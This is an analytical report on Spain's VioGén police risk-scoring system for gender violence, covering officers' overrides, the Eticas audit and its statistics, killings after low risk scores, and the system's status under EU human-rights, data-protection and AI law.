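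The team tried to recover one field, the relationship between victim and suspect. Partners and relatives have different risk factors, so a tool that confuses them will misjudge both. Officers had used 56 combinations of labels, which the team reduced to former partner, current partner and family. The team then used two models to infer the relationship from the officer's notes, which averaged 46 words: a random forest that weighted individual words, and DistilBERT, a small language model that takes account of context.

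| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of keywords | 70% | 64% | 66% |
| Random forest | 79% | 78% | 78% |
| DistilBERT | 83% | 82% | 82% |

Current partners were the hardest group to identify, because an officer who writes "her partner" may mean a man the victim has already left. The team therefore had the models refer uncertain cases to a person. When DistilBERT classified only the 60% of cases it was most confident about, its precision for current partners rose from 73% to 91%.

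The team trained and tested the models only on records where an officer had filled in the relationship. Notes on incidents where the field is blank may be vaguer, so the models could do worse on the records that need filling in. They also failed almost completely on fields where nearly every record has the same value. Today's language models would probably extract information from the notes better than DistilBERT, which dates from 2019, but they can't recover information that nobody asked for.

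Language models may be more promising for catching contradictions, so that officers can correct them before submitting the form. Myhill and colleagues saw a form on which an officer had noted that the man "keeps tabs on me" but had ticked "no" for control. A language model could easily flag that contradiction.

### When officers overrule VioGén

Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues counted how often officers kept or changed VioGén's recommended risk level on 252,689 follow-up forms. Officers kept it on 86.7% of the forms, raised it on 8.9% and lowered it on 4.4%. The last column of the next table, calculated from the published totals, gives the share of forms with a lowered level after which police recorded new violence within a certain time.

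| VioGén recommended | Kept | Raised | Lowered | New violence after lowering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unappreciated | 87.8% | 12.2% | not possible | |
| Low | 88.4% | 6.6% | 5.0% | 14% by the next form |
| Medium | 82.8% | 5.5% | 11.7% | 8% within 60 days |
| High | 75.3% | 1.8% | 22.9% | 16% within 30 days |
| Extreme | 61.7% | not possible | 38.3% | 11% within 7 days |

Officers disagreed most often with the highest recommendations. They lowered 776 of the 2,025 "extreme" recommendations, 485 of them to "high" and 291 to a level below that. Some of this is unavoidable, because an officer who disagrees with "extreme" can only lower it. But officers also lowered "medium" twice as often as they raised it. An "extreme" rating commits the unit to guarding the woman permanently, so officers may have been considering staffing as well as danger.

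Most of these decisions weren't followed by new recorded violence within the periods shown. Still, officers seem to have discarded useful information. When VioGén recommended "low" and the officer chose "unappreciated", police recorded new violence by the next form in 14.3% of cases. When VioGén recommended "unappreciated" and the officer agreed, the figure was at most 9.5%. Both groups of women had the same applied risk level, so a difference in protection is unlikely to explain the gap.

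The usual acceptance figure is higher, at 95%. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) takes it from a 2014 doctoral thesis, which predates the forms used in the follow-up data. The audit also restates it as 95% of officers never changing the score. But a 95% acceptance rate could mean that every officer changes one recommendation in twenty, or that a few change many and the rest none. The follow-up figures cover far more recent forms but leave out first reports, when an officer knows the couple least.

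Eticas also states that officers can only raise a level, which seems to contradict the 11,129 forms on which officers lowered it. At least part of the discrepancy arises because most of the forms predate the March 2019 protocol that Eticas describes. VioGén evidently accepted lower levels at first reports too. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a case, later the subject of a court judgment, in which VioGén recommended "low" and Guardia Civil officers entered "unappreciated" without making further enquiries.

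The current protocol doesn't let officers lower a risk level, so an officer who thinks a level is too high has a reason to reconsider a doubtful "yes" on the form instead. Researchers can't count answers changed this way on a first report, as they once could with lowered levels, because only the last version of the form is kept.

### Agreement and over-reliance

Eticas treats the 95% as evidence that VioGén is in practice an automated system and that officers rely on it instead of their own judgement. Spanish law requires public bodies to name who is responsible for supervising and auditing fully automated decisions, and Eticas argues that this requirement should apply to VioGén. The ministry regards VioGén as a system that only makes recommendations.

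High agreement between officers and VioGén is compatible with both views. An officer who has filled in 35 answers about jealousy, threats and weapons has the same evidence that VioGén uses and may reach the same conclusion independently. She may also accept the system's score because other women are waiting, or she may have chosen her answers to produce a particular risk level. Myhill and colleagues met British officers who graded a low-risk case as medium so that the family would get bereavement support, which meant that the form and the grade agreed although neither reflected the danger.

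Even if officers accepted VioGén's risk levels much less often, that would prove little about whether they use the system well. Officers who changed half of all levels at random, for example, would rely on VioGén less and protect women worse. Over-reliance means accepting a recommendation that the officer had grounds to reject, so to measure it, researchers need cases where the recommendation was wrong and the officer could have known it.

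One way to test whether officers rely too much on VioGén is to have them enter their own risk level before they see the system's. If they then change theirs to match, and the changes make their ratings less accurate, they rely on it too much. Another way is to compare women just below and just above one of the score's thresholds. Officers who judged for themselves would give both groups similar levels, so a sharp jump in the applied level at the threshold would show how strongly the recommendation sways them. This test works better on the older data, because officers must now apply at least the recommended level, and a jump in current data would only show that they follow the rule.

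Eticas cites a 2020 article that found officers relied more on the automatic score when the pandemic increased their workload. The ministry could compare busy and quiet shifts at the same station to check whether officers raise the risk level less often when they have less time.

### The Eticas audit

The ministry met Eticas only after a member of congress intervened. Eticas then offered to audit VioGén confidentially and for free, but says the ministry never accepted or provided the data. In 2021 Eticas began auditing the system from outside with the Ana Bella Foundation, an organisation of women who have survived partner violence.

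The seven-month audit used published studies, interviews and a public register of killings. An experienced interviewer spoke by phone to 31 women who had gone through VioGén between 2019 and 2021 in Andalusia, Valencia, Madrid or Galicia. Seven lawyers answered an online survey, and two representatives of the foundation gave interviews.

Over 80% of the women described problems with the questionnaire. Some had answered it while still in shock from the attack, and one had an anxiety attack and went to hospital. Thirty-five percent said nobody had told them their risk level. One woman thought the score was the distance in metres for a restraining order. 48% judged their experience negatively, 32% had mixed views and 19% were positive. All seven lawyers had little trust in VioGén, and some said it neglected psychological violence.

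The accounts also suggest that, in Spain, the officer a woman meets can affect her case before the form is filled in. Police in one city refused a migrant woman's complaint and told her to go back to her country. Police in another city accepted it, and VioGén rated her risk as high. Another woman waited at the station from 4 p.m. until 4 a.m. for the shift to change, because the first officer had called her a liar. Validation studies can't detect such failures, because no form is filled in for a woman who gives up.

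Women without legal residence can obtain legal status under Spanish law if a court confirms the violence and grants protection, but Eticas says that deportation proceedings start if the court doesn't. At the time, VioGén rated about 45% of active cases as "unappreciated". A woman who knew this might reasonably fear that reporting would leave her worse off than staying silent. The audit doesn't report how many of the 31 were migrants, so their accounts show that these barriers exist but not how common they are.

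#### Women without children

The Eticas audit's best-known statistical finding is that VioGén gave women without children lower risk scores. The audit's register of killings doesn't support this, because it recorded whether a court had granted each woman a protection order but not her VioGén risk level. From 2009 to 2019, in the regions that use VioGén, men killed 126 women who had previously reported them. Eticas counted those without an order as VioGén's false negatives, although judges grant the orders.

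| Women killed after reporting | Total | With an order | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With children | 100 | 48 | 48% |
| Without children | 21 | 6 | 29% |
| Spanish | 80 | 34 | 43% |
| Foreign | 46 | 21 | 46% |

The difference between women with and without children is 19 percentage points. Eticas divided this by the average for all the women and reported it as 44%. With only 21 women in the smaller group, a gap this large would arise by chance at least one time in ten.

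A deeper problem is that the sample includes only women who were killed, so the share who had orders depends partly on how well the orders worked. Suppose that 100 mothers and 100 women without children will be killed unless an order protects them, and that judges grant orders to 50 in each group. The orders save 30 of the 50 women without children but only 5 of the 50 mothers, perhaps because the men still meet the mothers when they collect the children. Among the dead, 20 of the 70 women without children had an order (29%), compared with 45 of the 95 mothers (47%). The share is higher for mothers even though judges granted orders to both groups at the same rate and the orders saved fewer mothers.

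#### Other findings and recommendations

Eticas also concluded, on better evidence, that VioGén rations its highest scores according to police resources. The 2017 thesis that set out the VPR4.0 form gives the upper limits as 9.353 points for "unappreciated", 21.886 for low, 34.715 for medium and 45.284 for high, out of a possible 77.019. Its author wanted few missed cases and most serious cases above medium, but also a distribution that police had the resources to handle. He used expert judgement to double the weights of certain indicators, such as death threats. Resources therefore influenced the thresholds, but the thresholds are fixed, so a budget cut doesn't automatically lower anyone's score, contrary to what the audit implies.

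A further criticism is that 347 other women killed in those years had never reported the man, so VioGén could not have scored them. This is a strong argument for making it easier to report, but it isn't evidence that the H scale misjudges women who do. Only 21.7% of women in a national survey had reported the violence they suffered, so the lack of earlier reports also does not support Eticas's suggestion that most killings are isolated outbursts.

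Eticas recommended:

- removing barriers to reporting, and giving women a lawyer and psychological support before the questionnaire
- training more specialists, since only about 2,000 of the 27,000 officers who follow VioGén cases had specialised in gender violence
- requiring officers to justify the level in writing, whether or not they change it
- opening VioGén to independent audits and publishing the results
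- asking women regularly about their experience, and holding a public debate before adopting machine learning

The interviews support the first two well enough, even though the foundation's network may attract women with particularly bad or serious experiences. Written reasons would take officers' time, but they would provide the best available evidence on over-reliance. Finding the same sentence copied across hundreds of justifications would also be useful evidence.

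The ministry has since acted on one of the criticisms by abolishing the "unappreciated" level. Its reasons were close to those of the lawyers, who said that women felt disbelieved when they received that score. It is unclear whether the audit influenced the decision. Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025) makes a data protection course compulsory for everyone with access to the data, with proof of completion and periodic renewal. For training in risk assessment, the order only requires police to add the new rules to their programmes.

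López Quiroga (2026), in *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos*, reported in October that Madrid's regional government wanted an urgent review of VioGén's algorithms because only 1% of active cases were rated at high or extreme risk. That percentage alone can't show whether the scores are too low. The thresholds may be right if very few of the other 99% suffer serious violence, but checking this requires the case data.

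### Unequal errors between groups

A tool treats groups unequally if, for example, it misses a larger share of attacks on foreign women than on Spanish women. No published study compares VioGén's error rates by nationality, disability, age or place of residence. The audit found that, among women who were killed, almost the same share of Spanish and foreign women had protection orders, but the objections to its figures on children apply here too.

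British data on ethnicity are only slightly better. Gaps in the records limited Turner and colleagues' comparison. Cook and colleagues decided they couldn't test their models for ethnic differences at all, because most victims with a recorded ethnicity were white and they couldn't tell why the field was blank for others.

Filling in the missing fields would not be enough, because women in some groups may report fewer of the attacks they suffer. The next table shows two invented groups in which men attack equal numbers of women again. The tool is worse for group B, but police records don't show this.

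| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Women attacked again | 200 | 200 |
| Of whom the tool had flagged | 120 | 80 |
| True recall | 60% | 40% |
| Flagged women who report the attack | 60 | 40 |
| Unflagged women who report the attack | 40 | 27 |
| Recall in police records | 60% | 60% |

In group B, half of the flagged women who are attacked again report it, perhaps because officers visit them, but fewer than a quarter of the unflagged women do. Someone checking the tool against police files would conclude that it works equally well for both groups. Different reporting rates could just as easily create an apparent bias where none exists.

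To measure whether errors differ between groups of women, researchers would need each woman's answers, her recommended and applied risk levels, her country of birth, and whether she had a disability, children or an interpreter. They would also need an anonymous code for the officer who interviewed her. If foreign women more often meet officers who record few "yes" answers, the bias lies in the interviews, and changing the model's weights would be the wrong remedy.

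Data on new attacks have to come from outside police files. Interviewers could contact a random sample of women at every risk level after six months, speak to them in their own languages, and promise not to share information about their residence status. Detecting a difference in recall between 60% and 50% would take about 390 women attacked again in each group, or nearly 2,000 interviews per group if one woman in five is attacked again. The ministry could pay for the survey and give an independent team the matching scores without publishing anyone's case.

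## Killings after a low score and the duties of the state

Many people in Spain first hear of VioGén when a man kills a woman whom police had rated at low or medium risk. Such a death can reveal a mistake in her assessment and may also make the state liable.

### Three women

According to a 2024 New York Times article, Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with part of a wooden shoe rack in their flat near Madrid in January 2022. She told police that he regularly punched and kicked her, though she had never reported him before. VioGén recommended a risk rating of "low", and the police accepted it. Her husband spent a night in custody, and a few days later she obtained a restraining order. Her family and friends said he then moved to a flat less than 500 metres away and kept threatening her. Seven weeks after her report, he stabbed her to death and killed himself.

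Police wrote in their report that Hemid was tired during the interview and wanted to go home. Neighbours had heard her scream, and staff at her children's school had seen signs of trouble, but they told the newspaper that police never interviewed them.

Stefany González Escarraman, aged 26, went to the police near Seville in 2016 because her husband had punched her in the face and choked her. After an interview of about five hours, her risk was rated "unappreciated", the lowest level at the time. The next day, with a black eye, she asked a judge for a restraining order. The judge refused, citing the score and her husband's clean record. About a month later, her husband stabbed her to death in front of their children.

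Lina Guillén, a 48-year-old mother of four, reported her former partner in Benalmádena, on the Málaga coast, in January 2025. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports that he had been threatening her at home and that day had allegedly raised his hand as if to hit her. VioGén rated her at medium risk. Australia's ABC News reported that the courts refused a restraining order as a result. She died within three weeks. Her former partner allegedly strangled her and then started a fire.

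| | Level | Restraining order | Time from report to killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| González Escarraman, 2016 | Unappreciated | Refused | About a month |
| Hemid, 2022 | Low | Granted | Seven weeks |
| Guillén, 2025 | Medium | Refused | Under three weeks |

Each woman died before the routine deadline for reviewing her case. At the time, police had 30 days to review medium-risk cases and 60 days to review low-risk ones, and "unappreciated" cases without an order had no deadline. Reviews can't correct a mistaken initial score if the man attacks before the first review.

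Police would have followed up with Guillén within a week if her risk had been rated high, according to NDTV. Isabel Espejo, who heads the National Police's family and women's unit in Málaga, accepted that VioGén sometimes fails but said only the killer was to blame for Guillén's death.

The published accounts don't show whether VioGén's weights were at fault in any of the three cases. An investigator would need the completed forms to find out, and police haven't released Hemid's. If officers entered "no" for a danger the woman had described, better weights would have made little difference. If they recorded everything correctly and the total was still low, the problem lies in the questions, the weights or the thresholds.

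### What counts of killings can show

From 2007 to 2024, current or former partners killed 990 women in Spain, and police had assessed at least 247 of them with VioGén. The Interior Ministry said the 247 were about 0.03% of the 814,000 women who had reported violence. The ministry wouldn't disclose their risk levels, so The New York Times searched a judicial agency's reports and found the levels for 98 women who had been killed. Of these, 55 had been rated "unappreciated" or low.

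That is more than half, but an even larger share of all women had these ratings. The next table compares the 98 killings with the national caseload of July 2018.

| Level | Share of active cases | Share of the 98 killings |
|---|---|---|
| Unappreciated or low | 91% | 56% |
| Medium or above | 9% | 44% |

By these figures, a woman at medium risk or above was nearly eight times as likely to be killed as a woman at the lower levels. The ratio is about four with the 2024 caseload, in which 83% of women were at the lower levels. Both are rough estimates, because the reports cover 2010 to 2022 and the mix of cases changed. Protection may also have saved some women at the higher levels, in which case the difference in danger was larger. Most killings can therefore occur among women at the lower levels even if the scores rank women fairly well.

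The ministry objected that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner committed others. Those are good reasons to leave some killings out of a test of the scores. The ministry could show how many to leave out by publishing, for each of the 247 women, her last risk level, the date it was assigned and whether the killer was the man she had reported.

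A count of deaths isn't enough to calculate an error rate, which also requires the number of women at each risk level who survived. The count doesn't show how many killings police prevented, either.

The ministry calls it an "incontestable fact" that VioGén has helped reduce violence, and government figures show repeat attacks falling from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. But this share can fall even if protection has no effect. Suppose that 1,000 women report their partners and 400 are attacked again. Reporting then becomes easier, and another 2,000 women in less danger come forward, of whom 100 are attacked again. The total is now 500 of 3,000 women, so the rate has dropped to 17%.

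Of the 47 women killed in 2026 by 23 November, 13 had previously reported violence and eight had restraining orders in force, according to Elia. The official count had reached 50 by 27 November, compared with 48 in all of 2025 and 49 in 2024, according to Mundo Obrero's *La violencia machista deja 50 mujeres asesinadas en España* (2026). RTVE reported the same count on 1 December. The Ministerio de Igualdad (2025) labels its figures provisional because investigators may later add or remove cases.

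The fiftieth victim of 2026 was a 34-year-old woman in Bilbao who had reported violence before and had a restraining order in force, according to Mercadal (2026), in *La violencia machista suma 50 víctimas mortales en 2026*. Counting her, at least 14 victims had made earlier reports and nine had restraining orders. Bilbao is in the Basque Country, which is outside the VioGén system, so her death is not evidence about that system.

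In the eight cases with an order, a judge had already recognised the danger to the woman and told the man to stay away, so a higher score could have helped only by leading police to enforce the order better.

The small rise over three years is weak evidence of a real change. If the underlying rate is 50 killings a year, the annual total will usually fall between about 36 and 64 by chance alone. A new protocol that saved five women a year would be almost impossible to detect in the annual totals.

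### Madrid's request for a review

*El Gobierno de Ayuso reclama al de Sánchez la "revisión urgente"* (Gacetín Madrid, 9 October 2026) sets out the Madrid regional government's case for an urgent review of VioGén. Of eight women killed in the region over the previous year, four had been rated low risk in VioGén. Only 132 of the region's 12,851 active cases, about 1%, were rated high or extreme risk. Ana Dávila, the regional minister for family affairs, wanted a thorough analysis of the algorithms and the questionnaires, which she said were still out of date. She complained that Spain has one officer for every 100 cases.

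The Interior Ministry appears not to have replied directly in public, and Madrid says that four of its five petitions on protecting women have gone unanswered. The ministry generally argues that killings are too rare to predict accurately and that VioGén reduces violence. In 2024, after former partners killed three women within 24 hours, the interior minister said he had "absolute confidence" in the system. *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas* (Bolaños, 2026) reports that a specialist prosecutor interviewed later in October called VioGén 2 a "good" tool, though not in response to Madrid.

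Madrid had a conservative government, the Socialists led the central government, and a general election was seven weeks away, so neither side was a neutral judge of the figures.

The four low ratings are too few to show whether the scores work. Madrid didn't say whether the other four women were in VioGén at all. If they weren't, every registered woman who was killed had been rated low risk. But about 84% of active cases nationally have that rating, so four women picked at random from those cases would all be rated low risk about half the time, even if the scores had no relation to danger.

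The 1% figure also does not reflect how quickly women move between levels. Espejo said that VioGén flags nine or ten women a month as at extreme risk, apparently in Málaga alone, while only 20 women in the country were at that level on 31 October. Police reassess these cases within 72 hours, so many women pass through the level without appearing in a monthly snapshot.

Lowering the thresholds would require more officers. If Madrid's share of high and extreme cases doubled, police would have to guard about 130 more women permanently or monitor their partners frequently. At one officer per 100 cases, the region has only about 130 officers for its entire caseload. Unless the ministry hired more, these officers would have less time for women rated at medium or low risk, and by Madrid's own count, four of the women killed had been rated at those levels.

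Madrid has a stronger case when it asks for the analysis itself. The ministry is already preparing the next protocol, so it accepts that the questionnaire needs new questions. But it hasn't published the rates of new violence at the four current risk levels, which would show whether the thresholds are set correctly.

Both governments also depend on services outside the police. VioGén recommends a forensic assessment in every case of special relevance, and there were about 14,000 such cases in October. Bolaños reports that the units that assess victims are overloaded and that some places don't have one yet.

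### The duty to assess the danger

Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Spain, protects the right to life. If the authorities know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to a particular person's life, they must take reasonable steps to prevent it. In *Kurt v. Austria* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights explained how this duty applies in cases of domestic violence.

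In May 2012 a woman told Austrian police that her husband had raped, choked and threatened her. Police barred him from her home and from her parents' flat, but the order didn't cover the children's school. Three days later he went there, fatally shot their son and then shot himself.

The Court held that authorities must respond immediately to a report of domestic violence and carry out an "autonomous, proactive and comprehensive" assessment of the risk to life. "Autonomous" means police can't rely only on the victim's view of the danger. "Proactive" means they have to look for missing information themselves. The assessment must also cover the children. If it finds a real and immediate risk, the authorities have to take measures that match it. A risk can be immediate even if violence isn't expected within hours, since domestic violence often comes in repeated cycles and gets worse over time.

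The Court said that checklists based on sound research can help make an assessment complete, which supports the use of tools like VioGén. It also judged the Austrian police by what they knew at the time. By ten votes to seven, it found no violation of Article 2, because the police had acted quickly and had no sign of danger at the school. The seven dissenting judges thought the assessment inadequate. A year later, in *Landi v. Italy* (2022), the Court found a violation after a man killed his one-year-old son, because prosecutors had remained passive despite repeated warnings.

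A killing after a low score is therefore not enough to prove that a state broke its duty, but the state can still be in breach even if police completed the form. In Hemid's case, a court could find that police were not proactive if they knew that neighbours had heard the attack and did not speak to them. Officers who enter only what an exhausted woman tells them late at night may follow VioGén's scoring rules correctly and still fall short of the Court's standard.

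A score that rates the risk to a woman can also mislead a judge deciding about her children. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes the case of Itziar P., whom police rated at low risk. She asked a judge to stop her former husband from seeing their two daughters, and the judge refused, partly because of the rating. Seven months later, in September 2018, her former husband killed the girls. VioGén includes questions about children, but researchers derived and tested its main score on new violence against the woman, so a low score is weak evidence that a man is safe to leave alone with his children.

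### When the Spanish state has to pay

In Spain, people can claim compensation for harm caused by a public service even if nobody behaved improperly. They must show that the service caused the harm and that they had no legal duty to bear it. The state doesn't have to pay for harm that nobody could have foreseen or avoided with the knowledge available at the time.

In 2018 Spain's Supreme Court awarded €600,000 to Ángela González Carreño, whose former husband had killed their daughter during an unsupervised visit in 2003. González Carreño had reported him many times, and a United Nations committee had already found that Spain had failed to protect her and her daughter. The killing predated VioGén, but the ruling confirmed that a family can win damages when authorities ignore repeated warnings.

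The family of González Escarraman won a judgment against the state in 2020 for its failure to assess her risk adequately and protect her. This is probably the judgment that del Pozo Pérez discusses, in which officers had lowered the risk level VioGén recommended. If so, news reports that blame the algorithm for her risk level leave out the officers' decision. The state is liable either way, since it employs the officers and runs the software.

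Causation will be harder to prove in court when police made no obvious mistake. A family may be able to show that the victim's risk level should have been medium instead of low, but they would then have to show that occasional patrols would probably have saved her. The studies of protection described earlier don't establish how often patrols stop a man who intends to kill.

A low score can also influence the decisions of people who should be checking it. The judge cited González Escarraman's score when refusing her an order. When Hemid's husband ignored the order against him, her brother-in-law asked her lawyer for help, and says he was told that police would do nothing because her score was low. Susana Pavlou, co-author of a European Union report on such systems, told The New York Times that VioGén "kind of absolves the police" of assessing the victim's situation themselves.

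### What the 2024 directive requires

Directive (EU) 2024/1385, on violence against women and domestic violence, requires an individual assessment of the victim's protection needs in every European Union country except Denmark, which has an opt-out from EU justice measures. The other countries have until 14 June 2027 to bring their laws into line.

Under Article 16, the authorities must assess the victim as early as possible, for example at first contact. They must consider the risk from the suspect, including repeated violence, access to weapons, drug or alcohol misuse, stalking and whether he lives with her. They must also consider her circumstances and her own view of the situation. They must then act on the assessment and update it regularly.

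VioGén already does most of this. The requirement to assess each woman individually may be harder to meet. A fixed form gives the same points for the same answer, whoever the woman is, and no published study shows how well VioGén works for disabled women or women who need an interpreter. The Spanish protocol lets officers raise the risk level to account for individual circumstances that the form doesn't cover, but whether they do depends on their training and how much time they have.

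The directive doesn't require a score, a particular list of questions or a minimum level of accuracy. A country could comply by using structured professional judgement, as Sweden does, or a learned model.

### Is VioGén an AI system in law?

Since February 2025, the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or from personality traits. The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts. A program that screened all men for likely abusers using their age, job and neighbourhood would be banned. VioGén starts from a report of specific acts by one man, so the ban is unlikely to apply to it.

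The Act also lists high-risk uses, which are legal but strictly regulated. VioGén fits two entries on the list. One covers AI systems that police use to assess a person's risk of becoming a crime victim. The other covers assessments of the risk that someone will offend or reoffend, provided the assessment isn't based solely on profiling.

But they apply only if VioGén is an AI system. The Act defines one as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers" from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules defined solely by people.

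VioGén's weights and thresholds stay fixed until the ministry changes them, and the program only adds up points. Both features count against classifying it as an AI system. Martínez Garay and colleagues describe it as an actuarial tool built with classical statistics, not artificial intelligence. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which aren't binding on courts, also exclude some simple, long-established statistical methods from the definition of an AI system.

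The exclusion arguably doesn't apply, because people didn't define all of VioGén's rules. Researchers calculated the weights from past cases, and the Act's preamble mentions deriving models from data as a form of inference. Still, adding separate odds ratios together is among the most basic forms of statistical prediction, so the exclusion seems the better reading, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

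The answer would change if the ministry adopted a learned model. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Spanish officials were exploring an AI component that could draw on other data sources and learn more on its own. Such a system would almost certainly be high-risk, so the ministry would have to document its data and accuracy, keep logs, train officers not to rely on it too heavily, and assess its effect on fundamental rights. A woman significantly affected by a decision based on the system could ask for an explanation of its role.

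The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest. Under the 2024 text, systems that public authorities were already using must comply by August 2030.

Because of this legal boundary, a woman wrongly placed at low risk would have a right to an explanation under the Act only if an algorithm set the weights, although she suffers the same harm if a person set them. The boundary also gives the ministry a reason to keep the old scoring method even if a better one becomes available. Spain could solve both problems by giving women the same rights against any score that affects their protection.

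### Contesting a level

To challenge her risk level, a woman has to know what it is and what the police entered on the form. In the Eticas audit, about a third of the women interviewed said nobody had told them their level. Luz, a woman from southern Spain who spoke to The New York Times, was repeatedly rated at low risk because fear and shame kept her from telling everything to the police, some of whom knew her personally. After a lawyer specialising in gender violence helped her, her level rose to extreme, which brought round-the-clock police protection.

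Luz needed someone to help her give a full account, not access to VioGén's weights. Most mistakes in individual cases probably come from incomplete accounts like hers, and officers can correct a first-report form for up to 72 hours. If police gave each woman a copy of her answers in her own language and a lawyer to go through them with, she could point out errors while they are still easy to fix. A violent partner might find the copy, so a lawyer or support service could keep it for her.

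Publishing the weights would let outsiders check whether the scoring treats some groups of women unfairly and whether a low score is reasonable for a given set of answers. The government has refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm, although the ministry's own researchers have published weights and thresholds for earlier versions. Information about faults has also been hard to get. In *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema*, Sánchez (2026) reported in November that Spain's Transparency Council, which hears appeals against refusals to release public information, had given the ministry ten days to disclose how many technical incidents VioGén and VioGén 2 had recorded.

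Publishing the exact weights would give little extra help to people trying to manipulate the score, because the questions are already public and it is obvious that answering "yes" about threats or weapons raises it. The main argument for secrecy is that a man who knew the weights might learn which behaviour to hide, and a woman might exaggerate certain answers to get more protection. Defence lawyers might also use the weights to accuse women of tailoring their answers, which is a real drawback, though they can already do so with the published questions.

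In 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give the transparency organisation Civio the source code of BOSCO, a program that decides who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. BOSCO applies eligibility rules and doesn't predict violence, so the ruling doesn't settle whether VioGén's formula must be disclosed. But it makes a blanket refusal harder to defend, especially as the ministry could release the formula without releasing anyone's answers.

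### Men scored before a conviction

The accused man also has an interest in the score. When police fill in the first form, no court has found that he did anything, and some accused men will later be acquitted. The score estimates future danger, so police can act on it without deciding whether he is guilty, much as a judge can when ordering pre-trial measures.

The accused man's fair demands depend on how the score is used. A phone call to the woman places no burden on him, but random checks on his movements intrude on his private life, and a restraining order may keep him out of his home. Only a judge can impose a restraining order or an electronic tag, and the judge must find both evidence of a crime and a danger to the woman. If the judge relies on VioGén's risk level to establish the danger, the man's lawyer needs to be able to question that level. This is difficult without the weights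 or any published figure for how often men at that level attack again.

EU law on police data, Directive 2016/680, requires police, as far as possible, to distinguish suspects from convicted offenders and facts from personal assessments. It also forbids decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone and are based solely on automated processing, unless a law allows them with safeguards that include human intervention. The ministry says VioGén only makes recommendations. *Prevenzione versus predizione del rischio* (Morondo Taramundi, 2025), a legal critique, describes it as a semi-automated system that determines both the level of risk and the protection that goes with it.

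Her description fits the man's position particularly well, because officers can't lower the recommended level except by correcting an answer. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. That case concerned the general data protection rules, which don't cover police work, but a lawyer could make a similar argument about VioGén.

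Letting officers lower risk levels again would reduce the woman's protection against error while increasing the man's. A safer remedy would be to let a specialist from outside the original unit lower the level, with written reasons, after speaking to the woman.

A suspect shouldn't automatically see the victim's completed form, because it may reveal that she plans to leave him, where she feels unsafe or which relative spoke to the police. The directive allows states to restrict a suspect's access to his data to protect other people. In court, a judge can decide which answers the defence needs to see and withhold details that would endanger her.
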